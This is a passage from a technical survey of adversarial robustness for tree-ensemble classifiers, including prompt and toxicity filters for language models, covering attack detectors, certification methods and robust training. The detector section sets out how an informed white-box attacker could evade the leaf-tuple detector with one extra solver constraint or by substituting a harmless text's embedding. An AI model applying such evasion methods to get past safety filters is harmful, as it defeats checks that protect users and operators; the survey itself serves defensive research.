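In the earlier example with five stumps, the attack changes which leaf the text reaches in three of the trees. If some harmless training text reaches the same five leaves as the altered text, the OC-score is 0 and the detector misses the attack. Five stumps have at most 32 combinations of leaves, so this would happen often. It should be much rarer with hundreds of deeper trees.

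Devos and colleagues tested the detector on eight image and tabular datasets. For each test, they mixed 2,000 ordinary inputs with 2,000 attacked ones, 500 from each of four attacks. On XGBoost models, the AUC for telling attacked inputs from ordinary ones was between 0.90 and 1.00.

The next table compares the OC-score with other detectors on XGBoost under four attacks. The leaf-tuple attack and an exact search look for the smallest change to the input and usually produce wrong predictions with low confidence. Veritas and the Cube attack produce wrong predictions with high confidence.

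| Detector (average AUC) | Attacks that leave the model unsure | Attacks that leave the model confident |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Variation in feature importance | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The model's uncertainty is a slightly better signal when the attacker stops just past the decision boundary, but the attacker can easily evade it by going further. The last two detectors look for unusual feature values and did little better than guessing. Attacked inputs often look normal judged by their features alone.

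The OC-score is also fast to compute, taking less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets. Keeping only a tenth of the training examples for comparison hardly affected its accuracy.

A high AUC can still mean many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of ordinary texts. Only 9 of its about 509 alarms are real. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that choosing the limit may be difficult in practice. False alarms are already a problem in network security. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe alert fatigue as one of the obstacles to using machine learning there in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*.

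None of the four attacks tried to evade the detector. Devos and colleagues prove that attacked inputs have higher OC-scores on average, but they assume that attacks produce unusual leaf tuples, which an informed attacker would avoid. Lindqvist notes that later attacks have bypassed many detectors for neural networks.

An informed white-box attacker could adapt the exact solver with one extra constraint. The attacker picks a training text of the target class and requires the altered vector to share most of its leaves:

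(sum of the leaf variables l for that text's leaves) ≥ K − m

Here K is the number of trees and m is the highest OC-score that the detector accepts. An attacker can evade the detector by repeating this for several training texts and keeping the smallest change. That change would often have to be larger than before, so the detector may still make attacks harder. Devos and colleagues did not measure how much harder.

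The detector also cannot detect an attacker who substitutes the embedding of a harmless text. If that text is a correctly classified training example, its OC-score is 0. An attacker who can only change the text may be harder to detect than these results suggest, because a reworded message has the embedding of a real text, whose leaf tuple may look more ordinary than that of an artificial vector.

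### Robust embeddings of categories

Kireev and colleagues studied fraud detection, where many features are categories, such as an email provider or a type of device. Their attacker has a budget in dollars. In their cost model, a Yahoo address costs $0.12, and a stolen Visa card costs $20. The defence represents each category as a vector and chooses the vectors so that cheap changes have little effect:

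1. Train a neural network whose first layer turns each category into a vector. Alternate between improving the rest of the network on ordinary data and improving the vectors on attacked data.
2. Merge vectors that are very close to each other by replacing them with their average.
3. Train ordinary trees on the merged vectors.

Without the second step, the robust vectors hardly helped the trees, because a tree can place a threshold between two vectors however close they are. After merging, two email providers can have exactly the same vector, and switching between them then has no effect.

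The table shows the accuracy of two boosted-tree programs before and after the defence. The classes are balanced, so guessing would give 50%.

| Data and attacker's budget | Program | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Online payments, $10 | CatBoost | 76.5% → 76.1% | 51.1% → 72.0% |
| Bank account applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
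| Bank account applications, $1 | CatBoost | 74.4% → 67.2% | 48.2% → 67.2% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | CatBoost | 83.3% → 79.7% | 71.7% → 71.9% |

On the first two datasets, the defence removed most of the damage from the attack, though on the second it lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 to 7 points. On the third, it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 3.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by at most 2.6, so it is worth using there only if attacks are common.

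This is stronger evidence than there is for the symmetry defence or the leaf detector, because the attack searched for changes to the original categories that fooled the defended model, and the result did not depend on secrecy.

The method does not carry over directly to sentence embeddings. A categorical feature has a fixed list of possible values, so a developer can merge some of them in advance, but an encoder produces a new vector for almost every new text. A developer could group the vectors into clusters and give every text in a cluster the same vector. The cluster boundaries would then replace the old thresholds, and a small change to a text near a boundary could move it into another cluster.

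A text encoder that places paraphrases close together does not by itself make the trees behind it robust, because the trees can still place a threshold between them. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier work that trained word embeddings to resist word substitutions, but a developer who put boosted trees on top of such embeddings would still have to check where the thresholds lie.

### Adding noise or paraphrases to the training data

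A developer could try two simple defences for an embedding classifier, either adding random noise to the training embeddings or rewriting the training texts and embedding the new versions. None of the studies above tested either defence on boosted trees. The closest experiments described so far are by Casadio and colleagues, who trained small neural networks on regions built from edited sentences.

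Adding noise to the training embeddings addresses a basic cause of brittleness, which is that the gain formula ignores how close a threshold is to the training texts. Suppose a text lies 0.002 from a threshold, and the developer adds copies of its embedding with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. About 42% of the copies land on the other side, so the threshold no longer separates that text well. For a text 0.03 away, only about 0.1% of the copies cross the threshold. Training would therefore favour thresholds further from most texts, if the data allow any.

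But random noise is much weaker than an attack. In the earlier rough calculation for Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 made 50 helpful reversals and lowered the score by 2.5. Randomly raising or lowering each coordinate by 0.01 would also cause about 50 reversals, but their effects would mostly cancel. If the reversals are independent, the typical net change is about 0.25, a tenth of the attacker's. A model can therefore classify noisy copies almost perfectly and still be easy to fool.

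Augmenting the training data with paraphrases and typing errors is useful because they move the embedding in directions that real texts can reach. But ordinary augmentation doesn't check which rewrites are most harmful, whereas an attacker tries many wordings and keeps the most effective one.

A developer could close part of this gap by preparing, say, 20 rewrites of each training text and adding only the one on which the current model does worst. The encoder doesn't change during training, so it needs to embed each rewrite only once. At the 35 milliseconds per text that Ahmed and colleagues measured, embedding 20 rewrites of 10,000 texts would take about two hours. The developer could then repeat the selection before each new tree with little extra computation.

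Both methods enlarge the training set, and Lindqvist's results suggest that this can add splits and bring thresholds closer to the data. A developer should therefore measure the minimal adversarial distance before and after retraining, as well as accuracy on rewritten texts. All rewrites of the same text must go in either the training set or the test set, because the model can otherwise score well by recognising texts it has already seen. Finally, the developer should run a text attack that queries the retrained classifier and uses kinds of edits that were not in the training data.

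## How can one prove that no small change flips a tree ensemble?

To prove that an input is safe, a verifier must show that no change within the perturbation budget can push the ensemble score across the decision threshold. For stumps, an exact answer takes very little computation. For deeper trees, a quick method adds up each tree's worst reachable leaf, but the total can be too pessimistic because a single input may be unable to reach all of those leaves. Slower methods check which leaves are compatible, so they can prove more inputs safe.

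The measurements for trees come from images and tabular data. The closest work on text, a 2026 study of filters for language models, verifies linear classifiers instead of trees.

### An exact proof for stumps

Suppose the correct class has a positive score, as in the earlier five-stump example. The verifier then needs the lowest score that an attacker can reach. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can move by up to ε whatever the others do, and each stump tests only one coordinate. The lowest score is therefore a sum of separate minima:

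lowest F = Σ_k min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of S_k(x_k + δ_k)

S_k is the combined output of all the stumps that test coordinate k. Andriushchenko and Hein compute the sum in three steps:

1. Group the stumps by coordinate and sort the thresholds in each group.
2. For each coordinate, go through the intervals between x_k − ε and x_k + ε, and record the lowest value of S_k.
3. Add these values.

If the total is positive, the input is certified. Otherwise, the values that gave the minima form a successful attack, so the method decides every input. With T stumps, the calculation takes time proportional to T log T, mostly for sorting.

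In the five-stump example, every stump tests a different coordinate, so each minimum depends on one threshold.

| Distance above the threshold | Lowest output at ε = 0.008 | Lowest output at ε = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.009 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.015 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.030 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The text is certified at 0.008 but not at 0.010. Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the exact minimal adversarial distance.

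This method does not carry over to the ℓ2 norm, for which the problem is NP-complete even with stumps, as noted earlier.

### Adding up each tree's worst leaf

A deeper tree tests several coordinates, so its output does not split into one part per coordinate. Andriushchenko and Hein instead treat each tree separately. They find the lowest leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add these values:

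lowest F ≥ Σ_t (lowest reachable leaf value in tree t)

To find the reachable leaves in each tree, the verifier starts at the root and follows both branches wherever the threshold is within ε of the input. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves, and Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter has at most 4,000. If the worst reachable leaves from all the trees add up to a positive total, no change within ε can flip the classification, but a negative total leaves the input undecided because the attacker may be unable to reach all those leaves at once.

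Suppose two trees test the same coordinate, whose value is 0, and ε is 0.02. Tree A outputs +1 if the coordinate is below 0.01 and −1 otherwise. Tree B outputs −1 if it is below −0.01 and +1 otherwise. The ensemble's score is the sum of the two outputs plus 1.

| Value of the coordinate | Tree A | Tree B | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 up to −0.01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.01 up to 0.01 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
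| 0.01 up to 0.02 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The score never falls below +1, so the input is safe. But the worst leaf of each tree is −1, and adding these gives a bound of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove it. An attacker cannot reach both leaves at once, because reaching A's requires raising the coordinate and reaching B's requires lowering it. These two trees are stumps, so grouping them by coordinate would give the exact answer, but that shortcut is not available for deeper trees.

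*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with three trees that vote. An attacker can move a feature from its value of 11 by up to 2. One tree tests whether the feature is above 10, and another tests whether it is above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, so the majority stays correct.

In practice, the bound is looser for some models than for others. The next table compares the bound with exact results for boosted trees of depth four. The robust models were trained with a method that minimises the bound itself, which the next section explains.

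| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary model, robust error | Ordinary model, bound | Robust model, robust error | Robust model, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 90.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 89.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 0.031 | 31.4% | 32.6% | 20.9% | 21.4% |

On the digits 2 and 6, about a tenth of the images are safe under the ordinary model, but the bound certifies none of them. For the robust models the bound is nearly exact, probably because a small change can cross few of their thresholds, so the trees rarely conflict. A developer who gets a poor certificate for an ordinary model should try a tighter method before concluding that the model is fragile.

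### Exact proofs with general-purpose solvers

The exact figures in the table come from the yes-or-no version of Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program. Andriushchenko and Hein report that the worst-leaf bound is orders of magnitude faster to compute.

The VeriGB tool from Einziger and colleagues also checks whether any change within the budget flips the class. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and linear arithmetic can be true. VeriGB builds the formula from the leaves up:

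1. For each leaf, every comparison on the path to it holds, and the tree's output equals the leaf's value.
2. For each tree, one of its leaf formulas holds.
3. For the ensemble, all the tree formulas hold, and the outputs add up to the score.
4. Every coordinate is within ε of its original value, and the predicted class is wrong.

If no values satisfy the whole formula, the input is robust. To save time, VeriGB first deletes every leaf that the attacker cannot reach. For models with several classes, it runs a separate proof against each wrong class in parallel.

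Einziger and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes per image on a machine with 36 cores. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that the solver left undecided when each pixel could change by one brightness level.

| Tree depth | 20 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.5% | 60% |

The solver had little trouble with models that had either many trees or deep trees, but it often failed on models with both. Results also depended on the data. On traffic signs, the solver left only about 1% of images undecided, even for the large models. On house prices, where the attacker could change just six features, it finished every case for models with fewer than 500 trees and 84% of cases for models with 500.

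### Merging compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues get tighter bounds without a general-purpose solver by using the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common point. Each box is an interval along each coordinate, and when every two intervals overlap, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so all the intervals share a point. A verifier can therefore check whether a single input can reach hundreds of given leaves, one per tree, by comparing the leaves' boxes in pairs.

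The problem can be stated as a graph problem. Each reachable leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of leaves that are all joined to each other. If a clique has one leaf from every tree, some allowed input can reach all of those leaves, so an exact verifier has to find the clique of this kind with the lowest sum of leaf values.

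With K trees of n leaves and d coordinates, the time for an exact search is at most proportional to n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. This is manageable for a handful of trees or coordinates, but useless as a guarantee for 384 coordinates. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees gradually:

1. Keep only the leaves that the attacker can reach.
2. Divide the trees into groups of two to four, and list the compatible combinations of leaves in each group.
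3. Treat each combination as a single leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum.
4. Add the lowest value from each group. If the total is positive, stop, because the input is certified.
5. Otherwise, merge the groups into larger ones and repeat.

In the example with trees A and B, merging them removes the impossible combination of −1 and −1. The remaining combinations sum to 0, 2 and 0, so the bound, including the constant, rises from −1 to the true value of +1.

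Chen and colleagues evaluated the method by using ten rounds of bisection to search for the largest ε they could certify. This ε is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. The table compares it with the exact distance for ordinary boosted trees. For the particle collision data, the exact distances cover 50 inputs instead of 500.

| Data | Coordinates | Trees, depth | Exact distance | Exact time | Proved distance | Merging time | Ratio |
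|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20, 5 | 0.049 | 0.06 s | 0.042 | 0.02 s | 0.86 |
| IJCNN benchmark | 22 | 60, 8 | 0.030 | 4.6 s | 0.026 | 0.10 s | 0.87 |
| Particle collisions | 28 | 300, 8 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s | 0.79 |
| Web spam | 254 | 100, 8 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.40 s | 0.66 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000, 4 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.59 s | 0.81 |

Merging small groups of trees recovers at least two thirds of the exact distance in about a second. Letting the mixed-integer program's variables take fractional values works badly, though it is a more obvious way to save time. On the digits 2 and 6, it took half as long as the exact program and proved a distance of only 0.016.

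### Searching the most dangerous combinations first

The merging method has at most about log₂ K levels, and each takes much more computation than the last. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) reports that the method often stalls after a few levels. The paper's own program is Veritas, described earlier as a fast attack. Veritas can also produce proofs, because it works in many small steps and always keeps a bound on how bad the remaining possibilities could be.

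For an input with a positive score, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a leaf in the first tree, then a compatible leaf in the second, and so on, keeping a list of unfinished combinations.
2. For each one, add the values of the chosen leaves to the lowest compatible leaf value in every remaining tree. No way of finishing the combination can score lower than this estimate.
3. Always extend the combination with the lowest estimate.
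4. Stop with a proof when the lowest estimate on the list is positive.

With trees A and B, the first estimate is −1. Choosing A's −1 leaf rules out all but B's +1 leaf, while choosing A's +1 leaf allows B's −1 leaf. The estimate is +1 in both cases, so the proof is complete after choosing leaves from only one tree.

Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, so it finishes some combinations sooner. A finished combination with the wrong class is an attack, so Veritas can narrow the range from both sides until time runs out.

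Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on handwritten digits with a model of 50 trees of depth five. For each of 1,260 pairs of an image and a target digit, they ran ten rounds of bisection with at most ten seconds per round. In 99% of cases, Veritas proved that it had found the exact minimal distance. It gave a tighter bound on the score than clique merging in all 12,600 rounds, and in 59% of them it reached clique merging's bound more than 1,000 times faster. The tighter bounds led to a larger proved distance in only 15.5% of cases, so clique merging was often good enough.

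Larger regions are harder to search. When Devos and colleagues replaced the small neighbourhood with random limits on the features, Veritas often failed to find the exact worst score within 30 seconds. It still gave upper and lower bounds on that score, and on three of four datasets these were within 50% of each other in more than 95% of the unsolved cases.

### Models built to be easy to verify

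A developer who can still choose the model can avoid the conflicts between trees by using the large-spread ensembles of Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues. In these ensembles, if two trees test the same coordinate, their thresholds for it must be more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move a coordinate only within an interval of width 2ε, so changing one coordinate can cross thresholds in at most one tree. The best attacks on different trees then use different coordinates, and the attacker can combine them without conflict.

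For boosted trees under the ℓ∞ norm, adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf gives the exact worst-case score if different trees' thresholds on the same coordinate are far enough apart. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) prove that verifying such a model takes time proportional to its number of nodes. To train one, they changed LightGBM to reject any threshold too close to one that an earlier tree uses for the same coordinate. Training may run out of allowed thresholds and stop early.

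The table shows results for the largest ℓ∞ budget tested on each dataset. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error. It is a range for the ordinary models because Silva, an exact verifier for tree ensembles, did not finish some inputs within ten seconds. The times are for 500 inputs, and the restricted and ordinary models being compared are the same size.

| Data and budget | Accuracy, ordinary and restricted | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, restricted | Time, ordinary | Time, restricted |
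|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0.015 | 97% and 97% | 47% to 89% | 88% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.03 | 99% and 99% | 75% to 95% | 97% | 3 s | 3 s |
| Web spam, 0.0008 | 99% and 99% | 61% to 97% | 96% | 2,142 s | 4 s |

The restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy here, and it made the proofs on two datasets hundreds of times faster. On the digits, an ordinary model was also easy to verify, and Calzavara and colleagues could not explain why.

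The earlier version for majority votes could lose more accuracy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues trained a random forest, selected trees with few conflicts, and moved the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. With 101 trees, accuracy on a malware dataset fell from 98% to about 88%. On images of the digits 2 and 6, accuracy did not fall, and verifying the whole test set took 129 seconds. Silva took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, and even a ten-minute limit left 166 images undecided.

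For boosted trees, the benefit is smaller under other norms. An attacker with an ℓ0 or ℓ1 budget has to choose which trees to attack, since a large drop in the score may use up more of the budget. Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is still NP-hard. It resembles the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, and a standard method for that problem works well when the budget is a small whole number, such as three changed features.

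On sentence embeddings, the restriction would limit the size of the model. If a coordinate's values span 0.2 and ε is 0.01, at most ten different trees can test that coordinate. With 384 coordinates, the model can have 3,840 thresholds, counting one per tree on each coordinate. That is just enough for 250 trees of depth four if the thresholds are perfectly spaced. With ε = 0.03, only four trees can test each coordinate, which allows about 100 trees. A tree can test a coordinate more than once without breaking the rule, but useful thresholds are rarely spaced so evenly.

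### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee by changing how the system classifies an input. It adds random noise to many copies of the vector and chooses the class that the model predicts most often. Suppose there are two classes, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the winning class has probability p. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

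σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the choice, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For most models, the verifier has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) shows how to compute the probabilities exactly for stumps. Because the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, the verifier can add the coordinates one at a time and track the probability of each possible total.

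With σ = 0.01, the five stumps in the example vote "harmful" with probabilities of 0.66, 0.73, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.999. The chance that at least three of them do so is 0.972, which certifies that no change smaller than 0.019 in ℓ2 distance flips the smoothed classifier. The guarantee does not cover the unsmoothed classifier, which flips after a change of about 0.0115.

This certificate is much weaker against an attacker who changes every coordinate slightly. In a 384-dimensional embedding, an ℓ2 distance of 0.019 guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ change of about 0.001. Andriushchenko and Hein note that smoothing is competitive only for small ℓ∞ budgets.

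Deeper trees share coordinates, so their outputs are no longer independent and the exact calculation no longer works. Sampling would still take fairly little compute for an embedding classifier, because the system adds the noise to the encoder's output and so runs the encoder once and repeats only the trees.

### What depth-two trees mean for the cost of proof

The best XGBoost model in Galinkin and Sablotny's search had 2,048 trees of depth two. The worst-leaf bound for such a model involves at most 8,192 leaves, so computing it takes almost no time. An exact proof may also be much easier than one would expect from the number of trees, though nobody appears to have tried one on such a model.

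Most trees give the same output everywhere in a small region. Suppose a tenth of the thresholds are within reach, as in the earlier calculation for a budget of 0.01, and the thresholds are independent. The table shows how many of the tests the vector can encounter in a tree are reversible.

| Reversible tests in the tree | How the tree behaves | Share at depth 2 | Share at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
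| None | As a constant | 81% | 66% |
| One | As a stump | 17% | 25% |
| Two or more | As a deeper tree | 2% | 9% |

The exact method for stumps handles the first two kinds of tree. Only about 39 of the 2,048 trees would test more than one coordinate. Galinkin and Sablotny's embeddings had at least 768 coordinates, so most of these 39 trees would have no coordinates in common, and the verifier could solve many small problems separately.

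A larger budget removes much of this advantage. With 30% of the thresholds within reach, about 310 trees would have two or more reversible tests, and many of them would share coordinates. Real models also use some coordinates far more than others, so their trees overlap more than this estimate assumes. Heavy sharing may be why the exact program took over an hour on the particle-collision data, where 300 trees of depth eight test only 28 coordinates.

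Exact verification can be hard even when every tree has depth two. MAX-2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies at least k clauses, each containing two variables. A tree of depth two can represent one clause by outputting 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. Adding a constant of 0.5 − k to the sum of the trees' outputs makes the total positive exactly when at least k clauses are satisfied. If the budget lets every coordinate cross its threshold, an exact verifier could solve MAX-2-SAT, which is NP-hard.

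The best measurements of the effect of depth are Einziger and colleagues' time-outs, which start at depth three. They suggest that a developer who needs proofs should prefer many shallow trees to many deep ones. As noted earlier, shallow trees are not always more robust, so the proofs may be faster without covering more inputs.

### What a certified box says about texts

If a box around a prompt's embedding is certified as "harmful", the classifier will give that label to every text whose embedding lies inside. To find out whether the certificate covers a new text, the operator embeds it and checks whether all 384 coordinates fall within the box's bounds.

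Because of the embedding gap described earlier, the label may be wrong for some texts inside the box, and many rewordings land outside it. An ℓ∞ box would have to be very large to cover even the typos in short sentences. Those typos changed the typical coordinate by about 0.034, and the largest of the 384 changes is probably around three times that, so ε would have to be about 0.1. Most coordinates of a unit-length embedding are smaller than that, so the box would cover much of the space that real texts occupy, and a useful classifier could hardly assign the same label everywhere in it.

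Chen and colleagues point out that their method works on any box with sides parallel to the axes, not just a cube, so a developer could also use it on boxes built from edited sentences.

If the list of possible edits is short, the developer can test every edited version instead of using the box. Replacing one letter in a 100-letter message gives 2,500 variants, which take about a minute and a half to embed at the 35 milliseconds per text that Ahmed and colleagues measured. If the classifier labels every variant correctly, this proves that no single-letter replacement in that message flips the label. Two replacements give about 3 million variants and take 30 hours, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

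Certificates for a test set also give little information about robustness on other texts. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that is robust on 70% of one small test set but 40% of another whose points lie close by. The paper proposes a stricter property called resilience. A classifier is resilient at an input if it is robust there and no allowed attack can change its prediction at any neighbouring input. If the neighbourhood and the attacker's budget both use the ℓ∞ norm, proving robustness over a larger box is enough to prove resilience. For example, a proof for ε = 0.015 covers attacks of up to 0.010 on every vector within 0.005 of the original.

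### Proofs for language-model filters

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify whole regions of harmful text instead of small boxes around single examples. They trained three toxicity filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each filter, the language model turns a prompt into a vector, and a linear classifier computes a score from that vector. They verified only the classifier, so their proofs don't establish which vectors the language model can produce.

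They drew a box around the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts, after rotating the axes to fit the data. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. The lowest score in a box is easy to find, because each coordinate simply goes to whichever end lowers the score:

lowest z = b + Σ_i min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i)

Here w_i are the classifier's weights, b is a constant, and l_i and u_i are the lower and upper ends of the box in coordinate i. As with stumps, the problem separates by coordinate. If the lowest score is above the decision threshold, the filter catches everything in the box.

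No set of boxes passed for any of the three filters. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three have safety holes, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the lowest score is at a corner where every coordinate is at its most harmless extreme, and there may be no text near that corner. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot turn such a point back into a prompt.

Some of the failures were probably also unavoidable. One of the two decision thresholds was the lowest score of any harmful text in the evaluation set. If the box contains that text, the lowest score in the box cannot be above the threshold. The same is true at the other threshold if the box contains even one harmful text that the filter already misses.

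The boxes also missed many harmful texts. In a separate check, a box built from 9,900 texts contained 83% of new harmful texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues think the larger model spreads harmful texts over a wider area. Llama's larger number of coordinates could explain part of the difference, because a new vector must be within the range of the old ones in every coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a new vector would fall inside the box about 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096.

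Their second approach replaces the boxes with a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the harmful vectors, and calculates the probability that a vector drawn from the mixture scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These certificates allow some harmful texts to pass, and their reliability depends on how well the mixture matches the harmful texts the classifier receives, which an attacker who looks for unusual wordings has no reason to keep close to the fitted distribution.

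Repeating the box test on boosted trees would take more work. The developer would have to rotate the embeddings before training, as noted earlier. Boxes that enclose thousands of texts would also span a large share of the trees' thresholds, which makes exact proofs slow. It would be more practical to start with small boxes around harmful texts that the classifier already catches, then count how many new harmful texts fall inside the certified boxes.

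## How are trees trained to withstand the worst allowed change?

Ordinary training scores a threshold by how well it separates the training texts, while robust training scores it by how well it would still separate them after an attacker had moved each one by up to the perturbation budget. Robust training has greatly increased the change needed to fool boosted trees on images, often with little loss of accuracy. The gains on tabular data are mostly smaller, and the loss of accuracy is sometimes large.

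None of the papers discussed here tests robust training on sentence embeddings. Their results on images and tabular data apply only in part, because a single embedding coordinate usually carries little information about the class.

### Scoring a split after the attack

In the ten-point example described earlier, ordinary training picks the horizontal line because its accuracy is 0.8 and the vertical line's is 0.7. Chen and colleagues' method compares accuracy under attack instead, and picks the vertical line because its accuracy stays at 0.7 while the horizontal line's drops to 0.

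Consider a split on coordinate j with threshold η. Only texts close to the threshold can change sides, and they form the ambiguity set:

all texts at the node with η − ε ≤ x_j ≤ η + ε

The robust score of the split is the lowest gain that the attacker can cause by choosing a side for each of these texts. Training picks the coordinate and threshold with the highest robust score. With m texts in the ambiguity set there are 2^m ways to assign them, and the program would have to find the worst one for every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore modified XGBoost to compute the gain in just four cases and keep the lowest:

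1. Every text stays where it is.
2. All texts in the ambiguity set go to the right.
3. All of them go to the left.
4. Those on the left go to the right, and those on the right go to the left.

Suppose a node holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, all with a predicted probability of 0.5. A threshold on coordinate 17 sends 80 harmful and 20 harmless texts to the left, but 140 of the 200 texts lie within ε of it. These are 60 harmful and 10 harmless texts on the left, and 10 harmful and 60 harmless texts on the right. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the four gains are:

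| Case | Harmful and harmless texts on the left | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No text moves | 80 and 20 | 34.6 |
| All go right | 20 and 10 | 1.8 |
| All go left | 90 and 80 | 1.8 |
| They swap sides | 30 and 70 | 15.4 |

A threshold on coordinate 52 sends 70 harmful and 30 harmless texts to the left. No text lies within ε of the threshold, so its gain is 15.4 with or without an attack. Robust training would choose this split over the one on coordinate 17 that ordinary training would choose.

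The approximation is fast, but it gives no guarantee because its four cases do not always include the worst one. At the threshold on coordinate 17, an attacker could move 30 harmful texts to the right and 30 harmless texts to the left. Each side would then hold 50 texts of each class, and the gain would be 0 instead of 1.8.

### What robust splitting gained and cost

Chen and colleagues trained ordinary and robust models with the same number of trees, though some robust models needed deeper trees to reach a similar accuracy. The table shows most of their results. The features run from 0 to 1, and each arrow points from the ordinary model's result to the robust model's. The label-only attack is Cheng and colleagues' search.

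| Data and training budget | Accuracy | Average ℓ∞ distance, label-only attack | Average ℓ∞ distance, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9, 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | not run |
| Clothing images, 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | not run |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.168 → 0.406 | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Diabetes, 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.060 → 0.139 | 0.047 → 0.114 |
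| Web spam, 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 | timed out |
| IJCNN benchmark, 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.047 → 0.054 | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| Forest cover, 0.2 | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 | not run |
| Particle collisions, 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | timed out |
| RNA sequences, 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 | 0.034 → 0.054 |

On the digits, the average distance rose fivefold with no loss of accuracy. On the RNA sequences, the error rate rose from 3.5% to 12.0%, while the exact distance rose by only about 60%. A likely reason is that many tabular features lack the nearly empty middle range where thresholds can be placed in the digit images.

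The budget may also have been too large for the RNA data. Andriushchenko and Hein later used 0.025 on the same data, an eighth of the earlier budget, so that robust models could keep an error rate comparable to that of ordinary models.

The distances without an exact check may be too large. For an ordinary web-spam model of the same size, the exact solver later found an average distance of about 0.0008, a thirtieth of the 0.024 in the table. The apparent doubling of the distance on web spam could therefore simply mean that the label-only attack worked less well on the robust model.

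Robust training occasionally improved accuracy, for example on the diabetes data. Chen and colleagues suggest that thresholds with few examples nearby are also less sensitive to random noise in the training data. Their method also improved single trees and random forests. It increased the distances in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms for single trees, although it trains against ℓ∞ changes.

### Choosing the leaf values as well

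Chen and colleagues change only how XGBoost chooses splits. It still computes leaf outputs from the texts' original positions, so even with a robustly chosen split, the outputs can be too large given the risk of an attack. Andriushchenko and Hein choose the threshold and leaf outputs together to minimise an upper bound on the loss under attack.

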